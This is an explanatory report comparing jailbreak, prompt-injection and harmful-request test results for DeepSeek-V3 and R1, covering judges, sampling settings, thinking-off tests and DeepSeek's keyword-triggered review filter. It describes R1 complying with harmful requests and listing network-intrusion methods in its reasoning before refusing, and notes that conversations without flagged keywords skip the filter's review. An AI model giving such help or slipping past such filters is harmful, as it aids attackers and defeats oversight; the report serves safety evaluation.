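| Phishing | Zhou and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
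| HarmBench | Marjanović and colleagues | 18.0% | 30.0% | +12.0 |
| CNSafe, Chinese | Ying and colleagues | 9.3% | 22.5% | +13.2 |
| CNSafe, English | Ying and colleagues | 12.9% | 62.2% | +49.3 |
| Risky questions not refused, Chinese | Zhang, Lei and colleagues | 40.2% | 32.4% | −7.8 |
| **Jailbreaks and other attacks** | | | | |
| In-house templates | *DeepSeek-R1* | 36.4% | 85.9% | +49.5 |
| WildGuard | Zhou and colleagues | 84.6% | 73.9% | −10.6 |
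| Prompt injection | Zhou and colleagues | 34.3% | 40.2% | +6.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by R1 | Marjanović and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.5% | +6.5 |
| CNSafe with jailbreaks | Ying and colleagues | Often 95–100% | Mostly 80–95% | Negative |
| 35 garak probes | Krishna and colleagues | 39.1% | 34.9% | −4.2 |
| **Harmless requests** | | | | |
| XSTest refusals | Zhou and colleagues | 2.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 |

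R1 did worse than V3 in 11 of the 17 rows, better in five and the same in one. Counting rows is a poor way to decide which model is safer, because the tests differ in size and overlap in subject, and some of the differences are within sampling error.

### Why the direction changes

R1 was 12.8 points safer than V3 on AirBench but 32.6 points less safe on the code-interpreter test. Both differences are several times larger than their sampling error, so chance can't explain the disagreement. The same research team ran both tests and used the same judge model.

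The safety gap between R1 and V3 seems to depend on the subject of the request. R1's largest deficits on direct requests often involve technical work, such as misusing a code interpreter or making chemical weapons, and it did no worse than V3 on DeepSeek's discrimination questions. Since most of R1's training consisted of solving technical problems, it may tend to treat a dangerous technical request as another problem to solve. But this pattern is at best a tendency, because R1 was much less willing than V3 to write malware in the garak test, and on CNSafe it did far worse than V3 in English even on discrimination.

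Which model looks safer also depends on how answers are scored. A cautious answer that explains a danger without giving instructions counts as safe in DeepSeek's test but earns no credit in a test that counts refusals. V3 can therefore look worse than R1 when researchers count refusals and better when they count harmful answers. The mix of attacks can also change the ranking, as the two ways of averaging the garak results show.

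A test can also hide R1's deficit if attacks on V3 succeed nearly every time, because R1 then can't do noticeably worse. But this can't make R1 score as safer than V3, so it doesn't explain the reversal on CNSafe.

Suppose that reasoning had one general effect, and changed the unsafe rate by the same amount $r$ on every test. The gap on test $t$ would then be

$$\text{gap}_t = r + s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the effect of all the other differences between the models, plus sampling error. The gaps run from −12.8 to +49.5, a range of 62.3 points. Whatever the value of $r$, $s_t$ would have to vary over the same range. If reasoning always added 10 points, for example, everything else would have to make R1 22.8 points safer on AirBench and 39.5 points less safe on DeepSeek's jailbreaks. A constant effect of reasoning would explain none of the variation between tests.

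More plausibly, reasoning has different effects on different requests. The garak results suggest that even one kind of attack doesn't affect all reasoning models alike. The tree-of-attacks probe succeeded far more often against R1 than V3, but in the Llama family it succeeded in 25.9% of attempts on the reasoning model and 48.1% on the non-reasoning one. The two Llama models also differ in size and training, so this comparison has confounders too.

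Comparing V3 with R1 can't show whether reasoning or safety training causes the variation. R1 might do better on AirBench because thinking helps it recognize a policy violation, and worse on code-interpreter misuse because thinking focuses it on the technical task. Alternatively, DeepSeek's safety data might have covered the kinds of request in AirBench well and the misuse of code tools poorly. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 usually refuses when its chain of thought concludes that a request is unsafe, and complies when its chain of thought doesn't consider safety. This fits both explanations, because R1's safety reward also scored its chain of thought and could have trained R1 to consider safety for some kinds of request and not others.

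## How test conditions change the measured gap

Two teams can test V3 and R1 on the same harmful requests and measure different gaps, because the result depends on which text the judge reads, whether a filter is running, which checkpoint the host serves and how the model generates its answers. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench results, R1 goes from 32 points behind V3 to level with it when only the judged text and the filter change.

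### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

A judge can grade R1's final answer alone or together with its chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* reports HarmBench scores for both methods, where a higher score means safer responses.

| | V3 | R1, reasoning hidden | R1, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the risk control system | 67.0 | 58.0 | 35.0 |
| With the risk control system | 96.0 | 96.3 | 89.3 |

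Without the filter, R1's deficit splits into two parts:

$$67.0 - 35.0 = (67.0 - 58.0) + (58.0 - 35.0) = 9 + 23 = 32.$$

Grading the chain of thought accounts for 23 points of the 32-point gap, and the other 9 remain when only final answers are graded. R1 presumably reasoned in both conditions, so the 23 points measure how often its reasoning fails the test when its answer passes, not how reasoning changes its answers. If DeepSeek graded the same responses both ways, which it doesn't state, about 40% of the responses with an acceptable answer (23 out of 58) failed once the judge could read the reasoning.

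DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property. For example, when a user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song, R1 tries to supply them instead of refusing. HarmBench counts this as unsafe, but it is a different kind of failure from helping someone make a weapon. DeepSeek doesn't report how many of the failures involved copyright. Copyright failures can't explain every HarmBench gap, because Marjanović and colleagues found a 12-point gap on requests in six categories that don't include copyright.

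Hiding the chain of thought made little difference to R1's scores on the other five public tests, and the changes may be noise. The score rose by 1.0 point on one test and 0.5 on another, stayed the same on a third, and fell by 0.9 on XSTest and 1.1 on Do-Not-Answer, a set of instructions that a model should decline.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade R1's reasoning and its final answers separately, using the same instructions for both. The table shows the share of each that GPT-4o rated safe, with V3's answers for comparison.

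| Test | V3, answers | R1, answers | R1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 38.8% | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| MITRE cyberattacks | 14.6% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Code-interpreter misuse | 82.2% | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 15.4% | 33.2% | 18.9% |

R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers on all four tests, by 2.6 to 14.3 points. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs showed the same pattern. Grading R1 on its reasoning would still not change which model does better on any of these tests. The WildGuard row is the least certain because its 33.2% doesn't match the 73.9% attack success rate that the paper gives for R1 elsewhere, which would leave only 26.1% of the answers safe.

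Zhou and colleagues describe two ways in which the reasoning can be less safe than the answer. In the more serious case, R1 works through useful techniques before deciding to refuse. When asked how to break into an organization's network, it considered several methods of attack before declining, so anyone who could read the reasoning could see them. In the other case, R1 notices the problem early but mentions some general information while looking for a harmless version of the task. This can also fail, because on most of these tests a response is safe only if it contains nothing that helps with the malicious request.

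Which text to grade depends on who will see it. Anyone running R1's weights can read the reasoning as well as the answer, and so can users of any service that displays it. If an application shows only the answer, the 9-point gap is the relevant one. Comparing R1's whole response with V3's answer also means grading far more text from R1, which leaves more room for a mistake.

### DeepSeek's risk control system

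DeepSeek's risk control system has two steps:

1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in discussions of safety and ethics. If it finds a match, it flags the conversation.
2. The system puts the flagged conversation into a review prompt containing 11 safety standards and sends it to V3. V3 writes an analysis and lists any standards that the response violates, and the system uses this to decide whether to retract the response.

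A harmful conversation that contains none of the keywords never reaches the second step, review by V3. V3 reviews its own answers as well as R1's. DeepSeek chose it for this role to balance effectiveness and cost.

The system had a much larger effect on R1 than on V3 in DeepSeek's jailbreak test.

| | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3 with risk control | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
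| R1 | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

With the system on, the gap in unsafe rates falls from 49.5 points to 2.0. The system mostly replaces R1's unsafe answers with rejections, and R1 itself is no better at handling jailbreaks. V3 still gives a safe and relevant answer to about half of the prompts, compared with about one in twelve for R1. A comparison that reports only unsafe rates would make the two services look almost equally good.

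V3 can evidently recognize many of the unsafe answers it writes. It gave an unsafe answer to more than a third of the jailbreaks, yet as a reviewer it caught nearly all of those answers. The review prompt probably helps, since it warns V3 that users may try to manipulate a model and asks it only to judge the response.

With risk control on, both models also had lower unsafe rates under jailbreaks than on direct questions (2.3% against 5.3% for V3, and 4.3% against 8.5% for R1). This may be because the jailbreak templates contain more of the keywords, so the system reviews more of those conversations.

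A test of DeepSeek's service therefore measures a model, a keyword list and V3's judgement together. This helps someone decide whether to use DeepSeek's app, but it is little guide to how R1 will behave on another company's servers. It is also a poor way to study the effect of reasoning, because the filter can hide a large difference between the models. On HarmBench, with the filter on and the reasoning hidden, R1 scored 0.3 points higher than V3.

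The standards go beyond safety in the usual sense. One requires responses to comply with local policies and laws, and another forbids advice on getting around network restrictions. If DeepSeek's app declines to answer a political question, the refusal may come from the filter rather than the model.

Results from the app and the API, which lets other programs send prompts to the model, may also differ. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), developers can turn on "basic risk control", a feature already in the app, for API requests from 13 November 2026. The log doesn't show what filtering the API had in early 2025, when researchers ran many of the comparisons. DeepSeek avoids this problem in its own published results for V3 and R1 by reporting scores with and without risk control.

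### Which checkpoint a name refers to

Developers reached both models in DeepSeek's API through general names, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`. The company changed the models behind the names several times.

| From | `deepseek-chat` | `deepseek-reasoner` |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Not yet available |
| 20 January 2025 | V3 | R1 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 |
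| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, thinking off | V3.1, thinking on |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, thinking off | V3.2, thinking on |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, thinking off | V4-Flash, thinking on |

The table leaves out two short-lived versions from September 2025. The API names pointed to the original V3 and R1 at the same time for only nine weeks, from 20 January to 24 March 2025. A researcher who ran the same program in February and April would have tested two different chat models, perhaps without noticing, since DeepSeek (2025) told developers that API usage "remains unchanged". The change log entry for R1's release also mistakenly lists `deepseek-reasoner` as the name for calling V3.

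V3-0324 is a particularly awkward substitute for V3, because comparing it with R1 is a weaker test of reasoning training. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek’s Updated R1 AI Model Rivals OpenAI o3 in Coding Capabilities*, V3-0324's training adopted reinforcement learning techniques from R1's. V3 already had some distilled reasoning, and the update went further. The GPQA score rose from 59.1 for V3 to 68.4 for V3-0324, closing three quarters of the distance to R1's 71.5. DeepSeek also lists better Chinese writing, in a style aligned with R1's, among the update's improvements.

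R1-0528, an update to R1, still uses the V3 base model from December 2024, but DeepSeek used much more computing power for post-training, Jia reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*. DeepSeek has not disclosed the fine-tuning data and methods, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*. If R1-0528 refuses more or less often than R1, outsiders can't tell whether more reasoning training or new safety data is responsible.

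V3.1 is a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes, so from August 2025 both API names gave access to the same weights, with thinking on or off. DeepSeek also trained the base model on another 840 billion tokens of text and updated the tokenizer. Comparing V3.1's two modes comes closer to measuring the effect of thinking than comparing V3 with R1 does, but it measures that effect in a different model.

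Other hosts made similar changes. GitHub (2025) added V3-0324 to its model service in April and deprecated the original V3 on April 11.

This problem is less likely to affect some published comparisons than others. Ying and colleagues released their paper in March 2025 and probably finished testing before DeepSeek replaced V3. It cites Zhou and colleagues' study, so the first version of that study is at least as old, though later revisions could include new tests. Marjanović and colleagues' study came out in April, after the switch, but they may have tested V3 earlier or used another host. Krishna and colleagues may have tested V3-0324 instead of V3, which would affect their whole comparison. The "DeepSeek Chat" in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* could be any of several models.

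DeepSeek's safety report gives version dates for the OpenAI models it covers, but not for V3 or R1. DeepSeek took some of the scores from the HELM website in April 2025, after V3-0324 was released. Those scores may well be for the original V3, but the report doesn't make this clear.

### System prompts and sampling settings

Even with the right weights, a tester can get different answers by changing the text around the request. DeepSeek's website and app use a system prompt with V3-0324, according to a copy of its model card in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3 0324*. A local test omits this prompt unless the tester adds it. The base model Pythia 12B refused far more often once its prompt described a polite assistant. Chat models are probably less sensitive to such changes, but a system prompt that mentions safety or the law could still change how often V3 and R1 refuse.

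VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that the original R1 needed a special marker at the start of its output to activate thinking, and that R1-0528 removed this requirement and introduced system prompts. A tester who left out the marker might have measured the original R1 with less reasoning than intended, or none.

Temperature matters too, and two tests with the same reported temperature may have run at different ones. According to the same model card, DeepSeek's API runs V3-0324 at 0.3 when a developer requests 1.0, whereas a local copy set to 1.0 runs at 1.0.

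The earlier temperature formula, which assumes that the first token decides whether an answer is a refusal, gives these rates for two prompts:

| Temperature | Prompt that the model usually answers | Prompt that the model usually refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% refused | 70% refused |
| 0.6 | 20% refused | 80% refused |
| 0.3 | 6% refused | 94% refused |

A lower temperature makes the model's more likely response even more common. It would reduce refusals in a test made up mostly of prompts the model usually answers, and increase them in a test with more prompts it usually refuses. So two models with identical tendencies can get different unsafe rates if one runs at a temperature of 0.3 and the other at 0.6, and which model gets the higher rate depends on the prompts.

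*DeepSeek-R1* reports using a temperature of 0.6 for its capability tests because always choosing the most likely token made long reasoning more repetitive and the scores less stable. It also reports a top-p of 0.95, which restricts each choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the simplified example, a harmful answer with a 4% chance would then never appear, since the refusal alone covers 96%. DeepSeek's safety report doesn't repeat these settings.

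Studies also need to state how many times they tried each prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of getting at least one. A study that checks for at least one harmful answer in ten attempts will report a much higher rate than one that makes a single attempt.

### Reasoning that runs out of space

Every test limits the length of a response. V3 usually finishes well within the limit, but R1 may reach it before giving an answer. DeepSeek allowed R1 32,768 tokens in its capability tests, and NVIDIA lists a limit of 64,000 for the tests of R1-0528. But when SiliconFlow (2025), a company that hosts models, introduced R1-0528, its sample request set the maximum at 512 tokens. If that maximum includes the reasoning, a researcher who copied the sample would often get no answer, since even R1's general training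 examples were much longer than that on average.

The effect on the unsafe rate depends on how the judge treats an unfinished response. Suppose that R1 would give harmful answers to 30 of 100 requests, and V3 to 20. The limit cuts off 40% of R1's responses, harmful and harmless alike, and the judge reads only final answers. If it marks a missing answer as safe, R1's unsafe rate falls to

$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.40) = 18\%,$$

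and R1 now looks safer than V3.

When Ying and colleagues tested DeepSeek's image-reading model, it often produced repeated characters or stray words, which the judge model classified as safe. They warn that this lowered the measured attack success rate without making the model safer.

A short limit can have the opposite effect if the judge also reads the reasoning. R1 sometimes describes harmful techniques before deciding to refuse, so cutting off the end would remove the refusal and leave the harmful part.

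A token limit that suits one checkpoint may be too low for the next. The Decoder reports that R1-0528 used 99 million tokens in an evaluation by the firm Artificial Analysis, up from 71 million for the original R1.

### The choice of judge

DeepSeek first used a smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B, to judge responses in its HarmBench evaluation, but found the results unreliable and switched to GPT-4o. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with HarmBench results from other judges, such as the Llama-Guard results of Marjanović and colleagues.

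A judge's mistakes matter most when they are more common for one model. Let $u$ be the true unsafe rate, $s$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. The measured rate is

$$m = us + (1-u)f.$$

Suppose that V3 and R1 both have a true rate of 20% and that the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers from each. It wrongly flags 5% of V3's safe answers but 15% of R1's, perhaps because R1 discusses risky subjects in more detail. The measured rates are then

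$$m_{V3} = 0.18 + 0.04 = 22\%, \qquad m_{R1} = 0.18 + 0.12 = 30\%.$$

The judge has created an 8-point gap between two equally safe models, about as large as the one DeepSeek found on direct questions. DeepSeek's agreement rate of over 95% with human judgements is reassuring, but this overall figure doesn't show whether errors were more common for R1. There is some reason to suspect that the errors were uneven. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that earlier research found that response length biases judge models, and R1 and V3 responses differ greatly in length when the judged text includes the reasoning.

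Testers also choose how to count refusals. In its public safety tests, DeepSeek counted a refusal by any external filter as a safe response, but in its in-house test it put rejections in a separate category. A service whose filter blocked every question would therefore get a perfect score on the public tests, while the in-house results would show that it had rejected them all.

### What a fair comparison must state

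Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the checkpoint, prompt, sampling settings, computing budget, stopping rule and judge as parts of a single system under test. Their experiments cover mathematics and general knowledge, but the argument applies equally to safety. For V3 and R1, a published comparison should give:

- the exact release of each model, the host and the dates of testing
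- whether any filter reviewed the prompts or answers
- the system prompt and the format of the conversation, including any marker that starts R1's thinking
- the temperature that the model actually used, the top-p value and the number of answers per prompt
- the token limit, how many responses reached it and how the judge counted them
- whether the judge read the reasoning, the final answer or both
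- the judge's version and instructions, and its agreement with people for each model separately
- separate rates for unsafe answers, refusals and safe answers

Identical settings are not always the fairest for comparing the two models. A limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off far more of R1's answers than V3's, and the temperature that works best for V3 may make R1 repeat itself. Evaluators can address this by testing each model twice, once at shared settings and once at its developer's recommended settings. If R1 is less safe than V3 in both tests, the settings are probably not the cause.

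## What changes when R1 answers without thinking

V3 and R1 have different weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, even under identical test conditions. A thinking-off test avoids this problem by running R1 twice, once as usual and once with its chain of thought suppressed. Researchers have mostly done this with smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. These models give far fewer unsafe answers when they don't think. Models designed to work with thinking on or off usually also give fewer unsafe answers with it off, but the difference is often much smaller.

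### Splitting the gap in two

If R1's unsafe rate with thinking off were known, the gap between R1 and V3 would split into two parts:

$$R1_{\text{on}} - V3 = (R1_{\text{on}} - R1_{\text{off}}) + (R1_{\text{off}} - V3)$$

The first bracket compares R1 with and without thinking, using the same weights. The second compares R1 without thinking to V3, so neither model writes a chain of thought. This second difference combines the lasting effects of R1's reasoning training with those of its supervised data, reward models and safety training, so it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training alone.

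*DeepSeek-R1* reports unsafe rates of 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3 on DeepSeek's jailbreak test, a gap of 49.5 points. The comparison also needs R1's unsafe rate when it answers without thinking. That number is missing, so the table uses three invented values for it.

| R1 with thinking off (invented) | Thinking (R1 on minus R1 off) | Everything else (R1 off minus V3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +55.9 | −6.4 |
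| 80% | +5.9 | +43.6 |
| 95% | −9.1 | +58.6 |

In the first row, R1 is safer than V3 when it answers without thinking, so thinking accounts for more than the whole gap. In the last row, thinking makes R1 safer, so the gap comes entirely from how DeepSeek trained the two models. Marjanović and colleagues write that R1's weaker safety raises questions about reasoning training, but those questions can't be answered from the total gap, which is the same in all three rows.

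Some research treats the whole gap between V3 and R1 as the effect of thinking. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) compares models in "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, and for DeepSeek it uses R1-0528 and V3-0324 as the two modes. For the distilled models, it uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the non-thinking versions, although DeepSeek made the distilled models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

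In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) did skip the reasoning of a full-size R1, the 0528 update. But they were studying attacks, and they counted harmful reasoning as a successful attack even if the final answer was a refusal, so their results can't give the missing number.

### How to switch thinking off

A tester can suppress R1's reasoning without further training the model by starting the model's response with the opening and closing thinking markers and nothing between them. R1 then continues as if it had finished thinking.

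*SafeChain* calls this setting ZeroThink and compares it with two others. LessThink fills the block with one short thought that the model can answer without thinking much. MoreThink removes the closing marker each time the model writes it, sometimes adding a word such as "Wait", until it has removed ten markers or the reasoning has reached 10,000 tokens.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) use the same empty block in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*. In another setting, Summary-Thinking, they put GPT-4o's summary of the model's own reasoning between the markers. The summary is much shorter than the original reasoning but keeps its main content.

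### Distilled models without thinking

*SafeChain* tested all three settings on six distilled models, with 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The table shows unsafe rates for three of the models, with Llama-Guard as the judge.

| Distilled model | Test | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | StrongReject | 80.8% | 4.8% | 28.8% | 69.0% |
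| | WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 7.2% | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| 8B | StrongReject | 53.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 38.7% |
| | WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 3.2% | 29.2% | 48.0% |
| 70B | StrongReject | 44.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| | WildJailbreak | 32.8% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 26.4% |

Part of the improvement under ZeroThink comes from the grading. The researchers assessed the reasoning and the answer together, so an empty reasoning block leaves less text that could be judged unsafe. When they graded the two separately, 22.4% of responses on StrongReject and 8.1% on WildJailbreak had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Averaged over the six models, ZeroThink lowered the unsafe rate by 57 percentage points on StrongReject and 41 on WildJailbreak. If grading accounts for 22 and 8 of those points, the remaining 35 and 33, approximately, come from safer answers.

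MoreThink also lowered the unsafe rate, which is evidence against the idea that thinking is simply bad for safety. But its effect on jailbreaks was small. Four of the six models improved by less than 4 points on WildJailbreak, which is within sampling error.

The full R1 was tested only with normal thinking, and its responses were unsafe 15.3% of the time on StrongReject and 37.2% on WildJailbreak. Suppressing its thinking could therefore lower its StrongReject rate by at most 15.3 points, whereas the 70B model's rate fell by 44.4 points. The distilled models also had only supervised fine-tuning, without R1's safety reward, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in R1.

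Zhao and colleagues counted refusals instead of safe answers and also measured general ability. They list the full R1 among their models but leave it out of their comparison of thinking modes. The table for that comparison shows three other models: the largest model distilled from R1, the Llama chat model that DeepSeek made it from, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Thinking | StrongReject refused | WildJailbreak refused | MMLU-Pro score |
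|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat model | 95.63% | 19.50% | 70.54 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Normal | 89.17% | 28.25% | 71.57 |
| | None | 99.17% | 89.10% | 41.17 |
| | Summary | 93.54% | 31.00% | 63.06 |
| QwQ-32B | Normal | 95.00% | 10.65% | 72.94 |
| | None | 98.33% | 59.65% | 48.24 |
| | Summary | 93.33% | 11.60% | 76.07 |

Because the table includes the distilled model's parent, the two-part split works here with measured numbers. For refusals of jailbreaks,

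$$28.25 - 19.50 = (28.25 - 89.10) + (89.10 - 19.50) = -60.85 + 69.60 = 8.75.$$

Llama trained on R1's outputs is slightly better at refusing jailbreaks than the original Llama, but this small difference is the net result of two very large differences in opposite directions.

Summaries of the reasoning barely changed how often either model refused jailbreaks, so the reasoning's length alone seems to matter little. A summary presumably keeps the reasoning's conclusion, and the model then acts on it.

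### An unfamiliar state

The +69.60 figure is hard to take at face value. DeepSeek trained the distilled model mostly on maths and code, which shouldn't teach it to refuse 89% of jailbreaks when its parent model refuses about 20%. The empty thinking block may be causing some of the refusals.

DeepSeek's training examples almost always had a chain of thought, so the model rarely had to answer a serious request after an empty thinking block during training. Without thinking, the distilled model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 30 points, to far below its parent's. The parent worked through the problems in its visible answer, which the distilled model could in principle have done too. Turning thinking off therefore doesn't make the distilled model behave like the same model without reasoning training.

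Empty thinking blocks may also be linked to refusals, as they were when R1 refused political questions. If R1 learned to skip its reasoning when it refuses, an empty block supplied by a tester would prompt it to refuse, and the test would exaggerate the harm that thinking does. This effect can't be overwhelming in the 70B distilled model, which scored 7.33 out of 10 without thinking on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, compared with 8.03 normally. A better check would be to send R1 harmless requests that sound dangerous, with and without the empty block, and count the refusals.

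The distilled models also vary. OpenThinker-7B, which another group made from a Qwen chat model, refused 12.45% of the jailbreaks with thinking and 14.10% without.

### Models built for both modes

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to answer both with and without thinking, so turning thinking off doesn't take them outside their training. This makes them better than the distilled models for testing the effect of thinking, though the results are weaker evidence about R1.

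*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests four small Qwen3 models with and without thinking. All four gave a larger share of unsafe answers with thinking, and the increase was significant in paired tests for the smallest three. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also finds more unsafe answers with thinking in three larger models, using 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), four models did worse with thinking on each of three tests, including HarmBench. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers the largest Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Its figures appear to be rates of unsafe answers to 120 harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks.

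| Source | Model and prompts | Off | On | On minus off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B, WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
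| | Qwen3-32B, WildJailbreak | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |
| *When Thinking Backfires* | Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 14.5% | 19.0% | +4.5 |
| | Qwen3-32B, HarmBench | 4.5% | 30.2% | +25.7 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | Qwen3-235B, harmful requests | 12.5% | 30.0% | +17.5 |
| | Qwen3-235B, jailbreaks | 56.2% | 63.5% | +7.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1, harmful requests | 28.3% | 26.7% | −1.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1, jailbreaks | 34.4% | 25.0% | −9.4 |

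Yang's results for Qwen3, unlike those for DeepSeek, also come from switching thinking on and off in the same model. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model, attack and test. The figures for one of the four attacks are almost identical on both tests, which suggests a copying mistake, but the overall increase is clear without them.

*SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made mid-sized ones safer, as they refused more often and gave less actionable answers. This partly conflicts with the other studies, which found that mid-sized models also gave more unsafe answers when thinking. The difference may come from the prompts or from *SafeRBench*'s finer scoring of risk.

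Most of these effects are much smaller than those in the distilled models. On WildJailbreak, thinking added 10.6 points to the unsafe rate of Qwen3-32B and 41.6 to that of the 32B distilled model, both judged by versions of Llama-Guard. Grading the reasoning explains some of the difference, and the unfamiliar state may explain some more. But Qwen3-32B's 25.7-point increase on HarmBench shows that thinking can have a large effect even in a model built to answer with or without it.

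DeepSeek-V3.1 is the closest of these models to V3 and R1, since its base model is an extension of V3-Base. It did slightly better with thinking on, but the differences amount to two harmful requests and nine jailbreaks, so chance could explain both. The same report gives V3-0324 a rate of 66.7% on the jailbreaks, so the change from V3-0324 to V3.1 with thinking also splits in two:

$$25.0 - 66.7 = (25.0 - 34.4) + (34.4 - 66.7) = -9.4 + (-32.3) = -41.7.$$

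With thinking turned off, R1 still showed about three quarters of its safety improvement over V3, so its new weights accounted for more of the improvement than thinking did.

### How far the reasoning decides the refusal

Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 usually refuses a request if its reasoning identifies it as unsafe, and otherwise complies. This suggests that the reasoning decides the outcome. If so, a jailbreak can work by keeping safety out of R1's reasoning or by causing R1 to misclassify a harmful request as safe. But R1 sometimes complied even after its reasoning had identified the danger, so that assessment didn't always determine the response.

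*SafeChain* also reports that safe reasoning tends to accompany safe answers. On WildJailbreak, 88% of answers were safe when the reasoning was safe, compared with 18% when it wasn't. This correlation doesn't show that the reasoning causes the refusal, because an obviously dangerous request could lead to both safe reasoning and a refusal, even if neither affects the other.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's chain of thought causally affects refusal. They gave 1,946 prompts to four reasoning models, two of them distilled from R1, and generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, both would vary equally, so the reasoning does affect whether these models refuse.

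In the 8B distilled model, the first sentence of the reasoning was sometimes enough to determine whether the model refused. The researchers gave it a request about identity theft and started its reasoning with different sentences. The model complied almost every time when the sentence presented the request as its own problem to work out, and refused all 15 times when the sentence noted that someone else was asking. The sentences had broadly similar effects on the other distilled model, perhaps because both had learned from R1. The researchers didn't test the full R1. If it behaves the same way, the style that DeepSeek's annotators chose for its reasoning may have affected its refusals.

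Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical that reasoning improves safety. They studied four open models, none from DeepSeek, and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. The classifier predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, repeated continuations nearly always ended the same way. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains wavered between refusing and complying, but most of these shifts had no significant effect on the answer.

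They also compared each model with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Where the outcome changed, thinking made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more compliant, while the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused more. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies, so the effect of thinking may depend on what a developer trains a model to think about.

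These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The prompt determines the outcome in most cases before R1 writes anything, and the first few sentences determine it in many of the rest. When R1 concludes after several paragraphs that a request is unsafe, it may often be stating a decision that was already likely.

### Fewer jailbreaks, but worse ones

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that thinking makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed, but makes the answer more dangerous if the jailbreak does succeed.

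Their model treats a response as a set of topics. Each topic $P$ has a harmfulness $f(P)$ and a level of detail $h(P)$, and the total harm is

$$H = \sum_P f(P)\,h(P).$$

Vague text about a dangerous topic does less harm than exact instructions. For a given jailbreak, let $A$ be the amount of possible output that the model treats as acceptable, and let $D$ be the part of that output people would consider dangerous. The ratio $V = D/A$ measures how vulnerable the model is to the jailbreak, and the expected harm is $V$ times the average harm of the dangerous part.

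The argument rests on two assumptions:

1. Thinking doesn't change what the model would tend to write in response to the prompt, or how many topics it would cover. It changes only which content the model considers acceptable.
2. Thinking rules out dangerous content disproportionately. Dangerous content makes up a larger share of what the model newly rejects than of what it accepted before.

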